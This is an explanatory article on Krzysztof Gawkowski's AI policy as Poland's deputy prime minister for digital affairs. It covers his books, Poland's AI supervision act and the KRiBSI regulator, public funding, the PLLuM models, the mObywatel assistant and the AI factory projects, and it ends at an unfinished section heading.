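# Krzysztof Gawkowski's AI policy as Poland's deputy prime minister for digital affairs

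## Who is Krzysztof Gawkowski, and what does he say about AI?

Krzysztof Gawkowski, born in Warsaw in 1980, is a Polish politician of the Left (Lewica), a junior partner in Prime Minister Donald Tusk's coalition government. He has been deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs since 13 December 2023, so he is the cabinet member chiefly responsible for Poland's AI policy.

Gawkowski had joined the Democratic Left Alliance, then the main party of the Polish left, by about the age of twenty. According to the Warsaw Security Forum's speaker profile, *Krzysztof Gawkowski*, he studied law and politics and sat as a councillor in Wołomin, a town near Warsaw, and later in the Masovian regional assembly. In 2019 he joined Spring, Robert Biedroń's new party, and won a seat in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. He led the Left's deputies until he entered the government.

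The same government created the Ministry of Digital Affairs in 2015, dissolved it in 2020 and restored it in May 2023, seven months before Gawkowski took over. The ministry is responsible for the state's digital services, including mObywatel, the mobile app for identity documents and public services. It also handles cybersecurity policy, drafts the Polish laws that accompany EU technology rules, and backs PLLuM, a family of Polish large language models. Dariusz Standerski, a secretary of state (the senior rank of deputy minister), handles much of the AI work, so the ministry's actions on AI are not always Gawkowski's own.

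Gawkowski's first AI initiative came quickly. In February 2024 he set up PL/AI, a team of outside experts to advise the ministry on where the state could use AI. The idea came from Miron Mironiuk, founder of the company Cosmose AI. The other six members named in Poland Weekly's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Team for Poland* also came from the technology business:

- Tomasz Czajka, who had worked at Google and SpaceX
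- Karol Kurach, who had worked at Google and Cosmose AI
- Marek Cygan, co-founder of Nomagic
- Łukasz Kidziński, founder of Saliency AI
- Kamila Staryga, co-founder of Rita Health
- Agnieszka Mikołajczyk-Bareła, a senior AI engineer at Chaptr

The team's founders picked ten areas of state business across security, education, public health, administration and development. They expected AI to speed up simple formal decisions by sifting data faster than officials can, to find contradictions in regulations, and to help the government plan five, ten or twenty years ahead. Gawkowski said he believed AI could "significantly improve the functioning of administrative activities" that matter to citizens. The ministry added that AI was a chance for the whole economy to leap forward. The team, a panel of founders and engineers, could only make recommendations to the ministry.

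### The laws around the minister

A large part of a Polish digital minister's job is to put European Union laws into effect. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets duties according to risk. It bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It places heavy duties, including documentation and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems in fields like hiring, credit and policing. For chatbots and deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, recordings or videos that seem real), the main duty is to tell people that AI is involved. Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations, which the European Commission enforces. As an EU regulation, the Act binds companies in Poland directly, without a Polish statute. But each member state must name its own enforcement authorities and give them procedures and the power to fine.

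The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU regulation, does something similar for online platforms. A platform that learns of illegal content has to act on it or risk liability. It also has to give users reasons when it removes their posts, and most platforms must offer a way to complain. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as those to elections. The Commission is the main supervisor of these large platforms. National regulators supervise the smaller ones, so Poland needs its own law here too.

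The president can refuse to sign any such bill and send it back to the Sejm. Deputies can override this veto only by a three-fifths majority, which means 276 votes if all 460 take part. The parties behind Tusk won 248 seats in the 2023 election. Karol Nawrocki, president since August 2025, ran with the backing of Law and Justice, the largest opposition party. Gawkowski's bills therefore need either Nawrocki's consent or many opposition votes. An EU regulation still applies if the president vetoes the Polish bill implementing it, but Poland may then lack an authority equipped to enforce it.

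### Before office: a book about surveillance

Gawkowski wrote *Cyberkolonializm* ("Cyber-colonialism") in 2018, well before he ran the digital affairs ministry. At the time, he had no seat in parliament and Law and Justice governed the country. The book surveys digital life for general readers in about 285 pages, excluding notes, and covers 3D printing, cryptocurrencies, car hacking, drones and smart cities.

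The book spends about six pages on AI, in the seventh of its eight chapters. That is half as many as it gives robotics. Transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits, gets about eight. Nearby headings include "Machine revolts" and "Switching off the human", and the last chapter is titled "An ending or the end of the world?" The opening chapter discusses work under the heading "Digital unemployment". So Gawkowski was already writing about the loss of human control and the loss of jobs in 2018, though he gave neither many pages.

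Gawkowski gives far more attention to surveillance. In the chapter on internet law, he worries most about surveillance by the Polish state. The police and other services could obtain telecommunications records without a court or prosecutor's order, and he counts 1,147,092 such requests in 2016 and more than 1.5 million in 2017. Courts received only summary tables every six months, which he thinks gave them no real way to judge whether a request had been necessary. He blames governments across the political spectrum for taking this for granted.

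Gawkowski also worried about website blocking. A law let the financial regulator, the KNF, put sites on a public warning list, and internet providers then had to block them automatically. He quotes the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, on the risk of mistakes and arbitrary decisions. He asks whether the authorities will soon be able to block an article simply because somebody dislikes it, and urges readers to sign petitions and join protests.

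He was more torn about the liability of platforms. He compared two cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Hungarian portal Index.hu had removed offensive comments fairly quickly, and the court held that a site is not, as a rule, responsible for what its readers post. The Estonian portal Delfi had, by his account, left such comments up for two months, and the court found it liable. Gawkowski recognized that a company made to judge a comment before any court has done so may delete lawful criticism. He also doubted that the parent of a child flooded with abuse would accept that the site bears no responsibility. He wanted child pornography and terrorist manuals removed, not just blocked, since a blocked page still exists, but under a precise legal definition that left little to lawmakers' discretion. As minister, he has had to take positions on the same problem in disputes over election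 deepfakes and Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.

In the chapter, Gawkowski discusses dependence on foreign powers mainly as a question of who can read Europeans' data. He calls the EU, and Poland with it, careless for accepting Safe Harbour, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States that let American agencies access the data with no European control. He has similar complaints about the agreements on bank transfers and airline passengers.

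He was warmer about the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. He called it a milestone, but doubted that anyone could yet say whether it would change much in practice. He described a person's new right to refuse profiling and decisions based solely on automated processing as very important. This is the part of the chapter closest to what he now says about AI.

### "The Invisible Revolution"

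Eight years later, Gawkowski devoted a whole book to AI. *Niewidzialna rewolucja. Jak AI przejmuje świat* ("The Invisible Revolution: How AI Is Taking Over the World") came out on 12 November 2026 from Helion, a Polish publisher best known for computing books. *Krzysztof Gawkowski napisał książkę o AI*, a launch notice in the tabloid Super Express, lists the book's subjects as daily life, the economy, the labour market, cybersecurity, how the state works and the growing role of algorithms in decisions.

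A later piece in the same paper, Super Express' *Donald Tusk zaczytany w książce Krzysztofa Gawkowskiego*, says the book begins with the origins and foundations of AI, then turns to health care, administration, infrastructure, the economy and geopolitics. Gawkowski also discusses ethics, power, information security and the future of work, as well as who creates algorithms, who controls them and who bears the consequences. On this description, the "taking over" in the subtitle mostly means AI spreading through institutions that people already depend on, and it is invisible because they do not notice it happening. The paper warmly recommends the book and praises it for avoiding exaggeration, though the subtitle itself seems exaggerated. Gawkowski gave Tusk a signed copy in the Sejm on 4 December and told the paper he was hoping for a review.

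Gawkowski's own remarks at the launch were brief. In a social media video promoting the book, he said people would learn from it "how artificial intelligence seduces us" in love, joy and "our life". He did not elaborate, but the word "seduces" suggests a worry that AI gains influence over people by pleasing them, and that they go along with it willingly. His other remark was closer to policy. He told Super Express that AI should be a tool for human beings and not an "invisible decision-maker" over their lives.

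Readers disputed Gawkowski's account of AI's history. In the free sample of his book, the chapter "The age-old dream of creation" opens with the claim that AI "did not come from the deliberations of scientists" and that no twentieth-century science-fiction author invented it either. Gawkowski traces it to people's much older longing to make a reflection of themselves, a better and more durable human who would surpass them and yet give them hope of living longer or never dying. He concludes that the project was less technological than "spiritual".

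On X, the programmer Christopher Keruac drew attention to the passage and expressed some disbelief that a digital affairs minister had written it. Bogdan Stech then criticized it in *Wicepremier napisał książkę o AI* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. He calls the opening claim historically inaccurate, "to put it mildly", and accuses Gawkowski of bending the facts to suit a thesis. Stech argues that modern AI grew directly out of work in science, mathematics and logic, some of it Polish. He cites the Lwów–Warsaw School, a circle of philosophers and logicians, particularly Jan Łukasiewicz's work on many-valued logic and Alfred Tarski's on semantics.

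Stech is right about the main point. The British mathematician Alan Turing asked in a 1950 paper whether machines could think, and the term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 research proposal by four American scientists. If anything, Stech gives the Polish logicians slightly too much credit. Their ideas did enter computer science, but today's systems descend more directly from the work of Turing and of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who published a mathematical model of the neuron in 1943.

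Gawkowski writes that the idea of AI did not come from science. He could fairly have opened a chapter on the "age-old dream" with stories about artificial beings, which are thousands of years older than computers, and said that the wish came before the science. He also contradicts himself about the older history, saying within a few lines that people could not have guessed at anything like AI and that the concept had been with them all along. This doesn't affect his policies directly, but it matters a little because he funds Polish AI research as a minister, and the passage leaves out the earlier researchers whose work it continues.

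Some internet users also alleged that AI had written the book, and Keruac mentioned a wider argument about whether AI had written the introduction. Spider's Web reports this as talk among users. A reader's feeling that a text sounds machine-made is poor evidence, and Keruac himself thought the later pages were the better find.

### What changed between the two books

The passage about immortality has precedents in Gawkowski's 2018 writing, which gave more space to transhumanism than to AI and discussed smart implants and the improvement of human beings. The new book's account of AI's origins seems to come from this earlier interest.

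His view of the state has changed much more. *Cyberkolonializm* describes a government that collects data on its citizens as though they were all potential criminals, and argues for restraining it through courts, transparency and public protest. At the launch of PL/AI, he described the government as a slow organisation that AI could make quicker and more useful. The two views are compatible, since a person can want the state to be both efficient and restrained. But his emphasis shifted when he went from being outside parliament to heading a ministry, and it is hard to tell whether he changed his mind or the shift only reflects his new job.

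Gawkowski's complaint about foreign dependence has widened from data to who makes and controls the algorithms. He discussed jobs and cybersecurity in 2018 and has returned to both. But the dangers he chose to put in his own words in 2026 were the seduction of people and the loss of a human say in decisions about their lives.

The second of these is his most consistent theme, and the hardest to reconcile with his plans for the administration. The experts he appointed in 2024 wanted AI to speed up simple formal decisions. That fits his principle if an official really decides and the citizen knows that AI took part, but much less well if the official approves several hundred machine-drafted decisions a day and reads few of them. The GDPR right that he praised in 2018 has the same weakness, because it covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a hurried signature may be enough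 to take a decision outside its scope. The phrase "invisible decision-maker" describes the problem well but leaves open how much human checking is enough.

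## What does Poland's AI law do, and what was his part in it?

Poland's Act on AI systems creates the authority and procedures the country needs to enforce the EU AI Act. Gawkowski's ministry drafted the Polish act, and he argued for it in the Sejm. His deputy, Dariusz Standerski, publicly explained many of the practical arrangements.

### From first draft to law

The ministry was consulting on a first draft by November 2024. The Polish Chamber of Commerce (KIG) objected in its *opinia do ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024) that the ministry had copied its model of supervision from the financial market. It also doubted that experts would work for the new authority unpaid, and called the saving illusory. The IT industry's chamber, PIIT, welcomed the ministry's acceptance of some of its comments in its *Stanowisko nt Rezultatu konsultacji ustawy o systemach AI* (2025), but argued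 that the draft of 23 June 2025 still concentrated on supervision and enforcement despite the promises about innovation.

The objection about pay mostly failed. In the version that MPs passed, the Sejm's *Ustawa z dnia 11 czerwca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the authority's chair and two deputy chairs receive salaries, while its other four members and an advisory council work unpaid. Among the smaller changes, the passed text omits a definition of "serious incident" that appeared in a 2025 draft and only referred to the EU AI Act's definition. MPs also retitled the bill's chapter on oversight of "artificial intelligence" to cover oversight of the "market" for AI systems. The new title is more accurate, since the act exempts scientific research unless researchers test a system in real-world conditions.

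The government's Committee for European Affairs accepted the draft on 4 July 2025, according to a ministry reply to MPs that the Sejm published. TVP Info reported that the cabinet later approved the bill. Its first reading in the Sejm was on 29 April 2026, according to IT w Administracji, a magazine for public-sector IT staff. On 11 June, the Sejm passed the bill by 421 votes to 3, with 18 abstentions, according to the daily Rzeczpospolita's *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę* (2026).

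A majority that size could have overridden a presidential veto if it had held, but President Nawrocki signed the act on 24 July. In Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026), Standerski predicted that the new authority would have a chair in October and start work in November. Most of the act took effect on 11 August. The rules on inspections, complaints and fines followed in late October, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026).

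The EU AI Act required member states to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and Poland's law took effect a year and nine days after that. Many other member states also missed the deadline. The Sejm did not cause Poland's delay, as it took only six weeks from the first reading to the vote. Almost ten months passed between the committee's decision in July 2025 and the first reading, and for most of that time the bill was with the government in which Gawkowski is a deputy prime minister. Because of the delay, until late October 2026 no Polish authority had the procedures to fine a company for breaking the EU's bans on the most harmful uses of AI, which had applied since February 2025.

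### The argument over the EU's own timetable

The missed deadline fell a month after Poland's presidency of the EU Council, which ran from January to June 2025. Gawkowski chaired meetings of the EU's digital ministers during the presidency. Its motto was "Security, Europe!", and cybersecurity was its top digital priority. In March the ministers met in Warsaw and adopted the Warsaw Call, a declaration on working together against cyber threats.

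By mid-2025, companies and some governments were asking the EU to postpone parts of the EU AI Act. Standerski sympathized, arguing in a 2026 interview with Rzeczpospolita that nobody could expect companies to adapt fully to complicated duties when the European Commission had not yet issued its guidelines. He also wanted Poland to go ahead with regulatory sandboxes, where firms test AI systems with a regulator's help, without waiting for the EU.

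The EU did give companies more time to meet the main duties for high-risk systems, which had been due in August 2026. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and EU lawmakers accepted it in 2026. The duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. Transparency rules, including labels for deepfakes, still began on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers also banned AI tools that "undress" people in pictures or produce sexual images of children, with effect from 2 December 2026.

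Standerski's argument is reasonable for companies, which can waste a lot of money preparing for a standard that differs from what they expected, but it is a much weaker excuse for a government. Poland did not need guidelines on high-risk systems to set up an office and appoint its head.

### Gawkowski's case for the act

Gawkowski gave safety and the economy as his main reasons for the law. When the cabinet approved the bill, he emphasized that the rules would protect the public, particularly where AI may become difficult to control, according to a paraphrase in *Poland Cybersecurity Draft AI Law Adopted*, a market note on the US government's trade website. He added that companies would get stable conditions and citizens would get more influence over how AI systems work.

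In the Sejm, Gawkowski talked mostly about the economy. He told MPs that whoever wins the AI race today wins the economic race tomorrow. He said Poland was not content to be a tenant who pays rent and uses foreign technology, and wanted to be the "architect" of these systems. Rzeczpospolita reported him saying that the act would secure Poland's move from customer to creator, and that the country was becoming the heart of Europe's digital development.

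The act cannot do that much. It allows the digital minister to fund AI research, but most of its articles concern supervision, procedure and penalties. A country could regulate AI very well and still rent every model it uses. The "architect" argument is an argument for Polish models and computing centres, which need money and engineers more than they need this act. The safety argument fits the act better, though mainly for harms from particular products. A Polish regulator can order a company to stop using a dangerous system in Poland, but the European Commission supervises the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

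### Who sits on KRiBSI

The new authority is the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence, or KRiBSI. It has seven members:

- a chair, whom the Sejm appoints for five years with the Senate's consent
- two deputy chairs, whom the chair appoints after an open competition
- one member each from the competition and consumer office (UOKiK), the financial regulator (KNF), the broadcasting council (KRRiT) and the telecoms regulator (UKE)

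Under the act, the Senate's failure to vote within a month counts as consent. The chair may serve two terms and may not belong to a political party. Parliament can remove her early only for listed reasons, such as a criminal conviction, a long illness or a conflict of interest.

KRiBSI decides by simple majority, with at least five members present. If only five attend, the chair and the two deputies she has chosen can outvote the others. The head of the data protection office has no seat, which is odd because KRiBSI will often deal with personal data. That office advises on sandboxes and has one place on the five-person panel that shortlists the deputy chairs.

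### One complaint, step by step

Suppose that a woman in a call centre in Łódź discovers that her employer uses software to judge from her voice whether she is cheerful enough. The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the text that the Sejm passed, her complaint would go like this:

1. She writes to KRiBSI online, or on paper if she cannot do so online. She describes the system, sets out the facts and explains why she thinks the employer broke the law.
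2. KRiBSI examines the complaint and can consult other regulators. If it sees a possible breach, it opens proceedings against the employer. It can also inspect the company, normally remotely and with at least seven days' notice.
3. The employer becomes a party to the case, and she does not. KRiBSI has six months to finish, not counting time spent on settlement talks.
4. If the suspicion is well founded, KRiBSI can issue a warning that tells the employer what to do, such as switching the software off. The employer has 21 days to report back. If it does nothing, KRiBSI can order it to inform its staff and can publish its refusal.
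5. If KRiBSI finds a breach and the employer has not settled, it issues a decision. The employer has 14 days to undo the effects, and KRiBSI takes its response into account when deciding on a fine.
6. The employer can appeal to the Court of Competition and Consumer Protection, a specialised part of the Warsaw Regional Court. KRiBSI has 14 days to correct its own decision first. An appeal suspends the fine.

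The EU AI Act sets the upper limits on fines. For a banned practice the limit is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small and medium-sized firms face whichever is lower, so a call centre with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000. A settlement can cut the fine by 20 to 70%, or by 30 to 90% if the company stopped the breach and reported itself. KRiBSI can't offer a settlement if the breach caused a death, serious harm to health, or serious damage to infrastructure, property or the environment, but it can if the breach harmed somebody's fundamental rights, as it would here.

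The worker can start the process and later read the published decision, but she has no say in a settlement and no right under the act to appeal if she thinks the outcome too lenient. In its impact assessment, quoted by Rzeczpospolita, the government promised that complaint proceedings would end in a decision with a right of appeal, but in practice that right belongs to the company.

KRiBSI can act much faster in an emergency. If an AI system directly threatens life, health, safety or fundamental rights, KRiBSI can order the operator to stop using the system or withdraw it immediately. These proceedings may last no more than seven days, which leaves little time to work out what caused the problem. Incident reports should help, because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to tell the national authority about serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

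Some complaints would fail at the start because the act does not apply to national defence, to national security work by the special services, or to military intelligence and counterintelligence. The exemption does not name the ordinary police, and the EU AI Act has a similar one. In *Cyberkolonializm*, Gawkowski had complained that the services could obtain phone records with no real outside check. Yet his ministry's act keeps supervision of the special services' AI within the government, under the prime minister or a minister who coordinates those services.

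### Help for companies

A company unsure how the law applies to its product can ask KRiBSI for an individual opinion. It pays 150 złoty (about €35), describes the system or the plan, and gives its own legal view. KRiBSI has 30 days to answer, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the company's own view stands. The opinion binds KRiBSI and any authority it consulted, and a company that relied on it can't suffer for doing so if KRiBSI later changes its position.

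Gabriela Bar, a technology lawyer, told Rzeczpospolita that this could be one of the most practical tools in the act. KRiBSI has to publish the opinions without names, so over time they could show how the EU AI Act works in practice. That depends on KRiBSI having enough staff to answer. Standerski expected recruitment to continue through its first months. If the regulator were overloaded, it would approve companies' own readings of the law by default.

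Sandboxes offer more help to fewer firms. KRiBSI runs a competition and admits the highest-scoring projects until it reaches a limit on the number of people affected. The winners test their systems for 6 to 12 months, during which KRiBSI can excuse them from some requirements, such as parts of the technical documentation. Small and medium-sized firms take part for free, while larger ones pay at most four times the monthly minimum wage. Afterwards a company has 90 days to ask for an individual opinion on its system, and KRiBSI must issue it within 14 days of the request. The ministry had considered a pilot with only some of these services for the first six months, but Standerski said it had dropped the idea and that a full sandbox would take three months to launch.

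Paula Skrzypecka, another technology lawyer, told Rzeczpospolita that the act would finally give the EU rules "teeth" in Poland, but she is sceptical of sandboxes and said she had never met a project that really took off thanks to one. She thinks a sandbox can help a company that is building a system for the public sector and needs to learn how officials work, but that real customers are a better test of an ordinary business product. This is only one lawyer's experience, but it suggests judging sandboxes by how many products reach the market sooner or in safer form, rather than by how many firms are admitted.

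### Choosing the first chair

The Sejm settled the procedure for nominating the chair of the AI commission (KRiBSI) on 4 September 2026. Either the Speaker or a group of 35 MPs could propose a candidate (Łozińska, *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?*, 2026). Six days later the transparency group Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska published *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), in which it and 21 other civil-society organisations asked the Speakers of both houses to publish the list of candidates and hold a public hearing. They argued that the first chair would strongly influence how Poland applies the rules, and that an open process would make an independent choice more likely.

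They got the hearing, but there was only one candidate on 11 September, according to *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* (Łozińska, 2026). She was Pamela Krzypkowska, deputy director of the GovTech department in Gawkowski's ministry. She had earlier run the ministry's research and innovation department, where she was responsible for PLLuM and two AI factories, and before that she had worked at Microsoft.

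At the Senate hearing on 15 September, civil-society representatives asked Krzypkowska about the regulator's independence, its support for business and the safety of users, including during elections. Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026) reports that she spoke for nearly an hour and a half and did not present KRiBSI mainly as an office for punishing companies. She argued that innovation and safety were not a zero-sum game, and that uncertainty about how to apply the rules could hurt companies more than the rules themselves. She called sandboxes a priority and wanted them to offer technical help as well as legal advice.

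She said her first inspections would cover emotion recognition at work, "undressing" apps and tools that make sexual images of children. The same week, she told a Sejm committee that she also wanted to check the labelling of deepfakes.

On 18 September the Sejm chose her as chair by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). The act had received 150 more votes than she did. The Senate still had to consent to her appointment, and by the end of the month she was giving interviews as chair.

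In one of these, Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), she differed from Gawkowski on control. She said that talk of AI agents taking over treats software as a person and draws attention away from the people who built it. She also suggested that fear helps developers sell AI, since announcing that a model is too dangerous to release makes it sound capable of anything. She wanted to focus on present harms, such as those from a system that decides who gets a job.

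Krzypkowska is right that developers should answer for what they build, but being responsible for a system is different from controlling it. A company can be fully responsible for an agent and still fail to predict what it will do, because developers train these systems rather than write out their behaviour line by line.

### How independent is it?

On paper, KRiBSI has decent protection. Its members are independent in their work for it, the digital minister can't dismiss the chair, and only KRiBSI can issue decisions on breaches.

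KRiBSI still depends heavily on the ministry for its daily work. The ministry provides its offices and administrative staff, and the inspectors are ministry employees. The act makes these employees independent when they act for KRiBSI, but their careers remain in the ministry. The salaries of the chair and her deputies come from a part of the budget that the minister controls. If the chair dies or loses her post, the minister picks which deputy takes over until parliament appoints a successor.

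The check on conflicts of interest is weak too. An advisory Social Council can ask the Sejm to dismiss a KRiBSI chair who breaks the conflict-of-interest rules, but KRiBSI chooses the council's members from outside nominations.

The arrangement is practical because sharing an office is cheaper and let KRiBSI start quickly, and because few people in Poland know AI, administration and EU law well. Krzypkowska's years at the ministry are part of what qualifies her. But it would cause problems if somebody complained about one of the ministry's own systems, such as PLLuM. Ministry employees would then inspect a ministry project on behalf of a chair who used to run it. At her hearing, she called PLLuM and Bielik, another Polish model, a national asset that "we must take care of". She could step aside from such a case, but the inspectors would still work for the ministry.

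### KRiBSI's first weeks

KRiBSI has started faster than the ministry predicted. The act allowed three months for its first meeting, until 11 November. By 2 November KRiBSI had announced on its website that it had met, opened online services and begun recruiting the Social Council. People can use the site to file complaints and request individual opinions. The first complaints were already coming in a month before the formal procedure began on 28 October, according to the headline of Krzypkowska's interview with Rzeczpospolita. The bans on "undressing" apps and on tools for making sexual images of children, which Krzypkowska had promised to enforce early, took effect on 2 December.

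## What has he tried to build, and what has been delivered?

Gawkowski's plan for AI is a national policy that runs to 2030. He and Standerski signed the foreword to the November 2025 draft, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 roku* (2025), which updates a policy from 2020. They wrote that the technology race was far from settled, and that Poland should use advantages such as a population accustomed to digital services. By 2030 the ministry wants:

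- at least 34% of small and medium-sized firms to use AI
- at least 80% of public bodies to use AI tools, and at least 1,000 to have piloted PLLuM
- court proceedings to take at least 30% less time
- the AI computing power in PLGrid, the national network of research computers, to grow from 3 to 40 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second)
- at least 50 firms a year to test their products in regulatory sandboxes
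- Poland to reach the top 10 to 20 in three international AI rankings, where it stood 36th, 34th and 24th

The 34% target for firms is very ambitious. Only 5.9% of Polish companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2024, and in the EU only Romania had a lower share. In the same draft, the ministry projects that Poland would reach just 6.8% by 2030 on its existing path, and compares this with a target of 10%. The 10% and 34% targets may count different firms, but 34% is still nearly six times the 2024 figure.

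Some of the other numbers don't match either. The ministry promises 80% more graduates in AI-related subjects, but its table of indicators shows them rising from 16,161 to 20,000 a year, which is 24%. It promises a 50% rise in doctorates, but the table shows them doubling. These are probably drafting mistakes, but nobody can judge the policy by these targets until someone decides which figures count.

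In June 2026 the AI policy was still a draft. Bankier.pl's *Przedsiębiorcy chcą „ulgi na adopcję AI”* (2026) reported that AI Chamber, a business association, wanted financial relief for companies that adopt AI and a short operational plan that businesses could understand. Three days later the government adopted the State Digitalisation Strategy to 2035, according to Interia Biznes' *Przyjęto nową strategię cyfryzacji państwa* (2026). That strategy covers the digital state as a whole, and its adoption did not bring the AI policy into force.

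### Where the money comes from

Several institutions hand out Poland's public money for AI. The funding chapter of the draft, published on gov.pl, mixes the ministry's own spending with larger programmes that already existed and also pay for other technology. The main sums, as they stood in November 2025, were:

| Purpose | Sum (PLN) | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish language models | 33 million so far, then 20–30 million a year | State budget | First sum allocated, the rest planned |
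| AI factories | 60 million in 2025, 162 million in 2026 | State budget | Planned |
| The ministry's other AI work | Over 100 million in 2025, similar in 2026 | State budget | 2025 spending reported, 2026 planned |
| Adoption of AI by institutions and firms | 200 million | EU funds | Not yet open |
| Deep-technology venture capital | 300 million, which private investors should at least double | Public budget | Pool set up |
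| SMART grants for company innovation | 1.3 billion | EU funds | Existing programme, not only for AI |

The ministry's own plans for 2026 therefore come to about PLN 290 million (€68 million). Standerski gave a much bigger figure in a late August 2025 interview, XYZ.pl's *Poland's AI future*, saying that the ministry had secured more than PLN 3 billion for AI for 2025, 2026 and part of 2027. But PLN 2.7 billion of this was a loan programme for companies at 0.5% interest, covering cloud services as well as AI. This is the €650 million digitalisation programme of July 2025, which draws on Poland's EU recovery funds. Cheap loans can be useful, but companies have to apply for them and pay them back.

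The AI Fund, which made headlines around the end of 2024, does not invest in anything, according to Standerski. Its council coordinates spending across ministries, because he had seen cases where two of them paid for the same project and the results went unused. This is a sensible reform, but a more modest one than the headlines might have led readers to expect.

### PLLuM

PLLuM is the clearest example of a project that the ministry promised and delivered. Researchers from a group of Polish institutions, led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology, built the first versions in 2024. The ministry released them in February 2025 as a set of 18 models with between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A second group, led by the state research institute NASK, then took over development.

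The researchers built the first "Polish" models on open foreign ones, from the American company Meta and the French company Mistral, which they trained further on Polish text. They then trained the models on example questions and answers, and on human judgements about which answers were better. This saved a great deal of money compared with training models from scratch.

Copyright limited the data available to train PLLuM. For the versions that anyone can use commercially, the team had about 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Polish text with suitable permissions. For the non-commercial versions, it could use up to 150 billion. A company that wants to sell a product built on PLLuM therefore has to use a model trained on less Polish text.

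By November 2025, the state had allocated PLN 33 million (about €8 million) to language models, a tiny sum beside the budgets of the leading AI companies. On PLCC, a 2025 test of 600 questions about Polish language and culture, the best of the first PLLuM models scored higher than Bielik but lower than the leading American models. The ministry's draft was therefore too generous to PLLuM in presenting precise and clear Polish as its advantage over models made mainly for English.

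An office may still have good reasons to choose PLLuM. It can run the model on its own servers, keep residents' data there and adapt the model to its own documents, none of which requires the world's best model. Bielik offers much the same freedom under a standard open licence and has a community of more than 4,000 people. The ministry plans to support both models.

By November 2025 few offices had made much progress with PLLuM, and the target of 1,000 public bodies was far from being met. Gdynia was preparing the first city pilot, with uses such as a chatbot for residents and a search tool for public notices. Łódź and Częstochowa had signed letters of intent, which commit a city to very little.

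### The assistant in mObywatel

PLLuM could reach its largest audience through mObywatel, an app that about ten million people had by late 2025. The ministry planned to finish adding a PLLuM-based assistant to the app by the end of that year. People would ask in ordinary Polish how to renew a document, apply for a driving licence, register a car, pay a tax or claim a benefit, and the assistant would list the papers they needed, estimate the waiting time and warn them of likely problems before they applied.

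The plan suits what language models do well, and help at night is valuable to people who work during office hours. But it could do harm if the assistant presents a wrong deadline as fact or leaves out a benefit. The ministry expected the assistant to reduce contradictory advice from different officials, but its errors could reach far more people than one clerk's would.

The ministry also intended to keep detailed logs of every conversation for quality control. Those logs could show who had asked about debts, disability or unemployment. When he wrote *Cyberkolonializm*, Gawkowski would presumably have asked how long the state keeps such logs and who can read them without a court order.

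### Five times faster in Międzyzdroje?

On 20 July 2026 Gawkowski visited the town hall in Międzyzdroje, a small resort on the Baltic coast, to see an AI system called ExtrAct. He said it would shorten an official's work "on average five times", as the Polish Press Agency reported in netTG.pl's *Gawkowski* (2026). He said the office now needed one employee instead of five to handle a month's notarial deeds.

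ExtrAct picks out the important details from notarial deeds, land registers and papers about land and buildings so that officials can work out property taxes. The IDEAS Research Institute, an AI institute the government set up in 2025, developed it with money from the ministry. Międzyzdroje was the first local authority in Poland to test it and had been testing it for seven months.

The evidence he offered for the figure was this one trial of what its makers call a proof of concept, and the minister judging it funds the institute that built it. A fivefold gain is plausible for copying details out of deeds, which is slow and repetitive. But the broader claim that AI will cut an official's work fivefold is greatly overstated. An official who spends one day a week on deeds would save four-fifths of a day, or 16% of the week. A fair measurement would also include the time spent checking the results,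 since a misread floor area means a wrong tax bill.

Gawkowski presented this as a way to move officials to other tasks, so that residents would wait less for those too, and not as a way to cut staff. He wanted other municipalities, including small ones, to use ExtrAct for what he called symbolic fees. He also said the institute would sell such systems in future, more cheaply than the market, because it "has to live on something". A low price would help small towns, but the ministry would then be funding a supplier, recommending its product and encouraging local governments to buy it.

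ExtrAct fits his rule about the "invisible decision-maker" as long as an official still has time to check the details, which is harder to guarantee if one person really does the work of five.

### The AI factories in Poznań and Kraków

The ministry's computing plans start with two AI factories, Piast in Poznań and Gaia in Kraków. Both are to work closely with LUMI, a similar centre in Finland. In August 2025 Standerski told XYZ.pl that the state had released PLN 400 million for Poznań, that the site was ready and contracts were being signed. He expected the centre to be fully operational by the end of 2026 and to focus on health care, factory automation and cybersecurity. He wanted companies to be able to apply remotely, without dozens of forms.

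Kraków was further behind. Poland had secured nearly PLN 150 million for it but was still waiting for a decision from Brussels, which came in October 2025. The Gaia consortium includes the academic computing centre at Gdańsk University of Technology, according to trojmiasto.pl's *Gigafabryka AI za ponad 10 mld zł. Trójmiasto ma kompetencje* (2026).

Standerski's two sums add up to nearly PLN 550 million, while the state budget plans for 2025 and 2026 contain only PLN 222 million for AI factories. The rest presumably comes from other public sources or other years, and money described as "secured" has not necessarily been spent.

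### From the Baltic AI Gigafactory to a European tender

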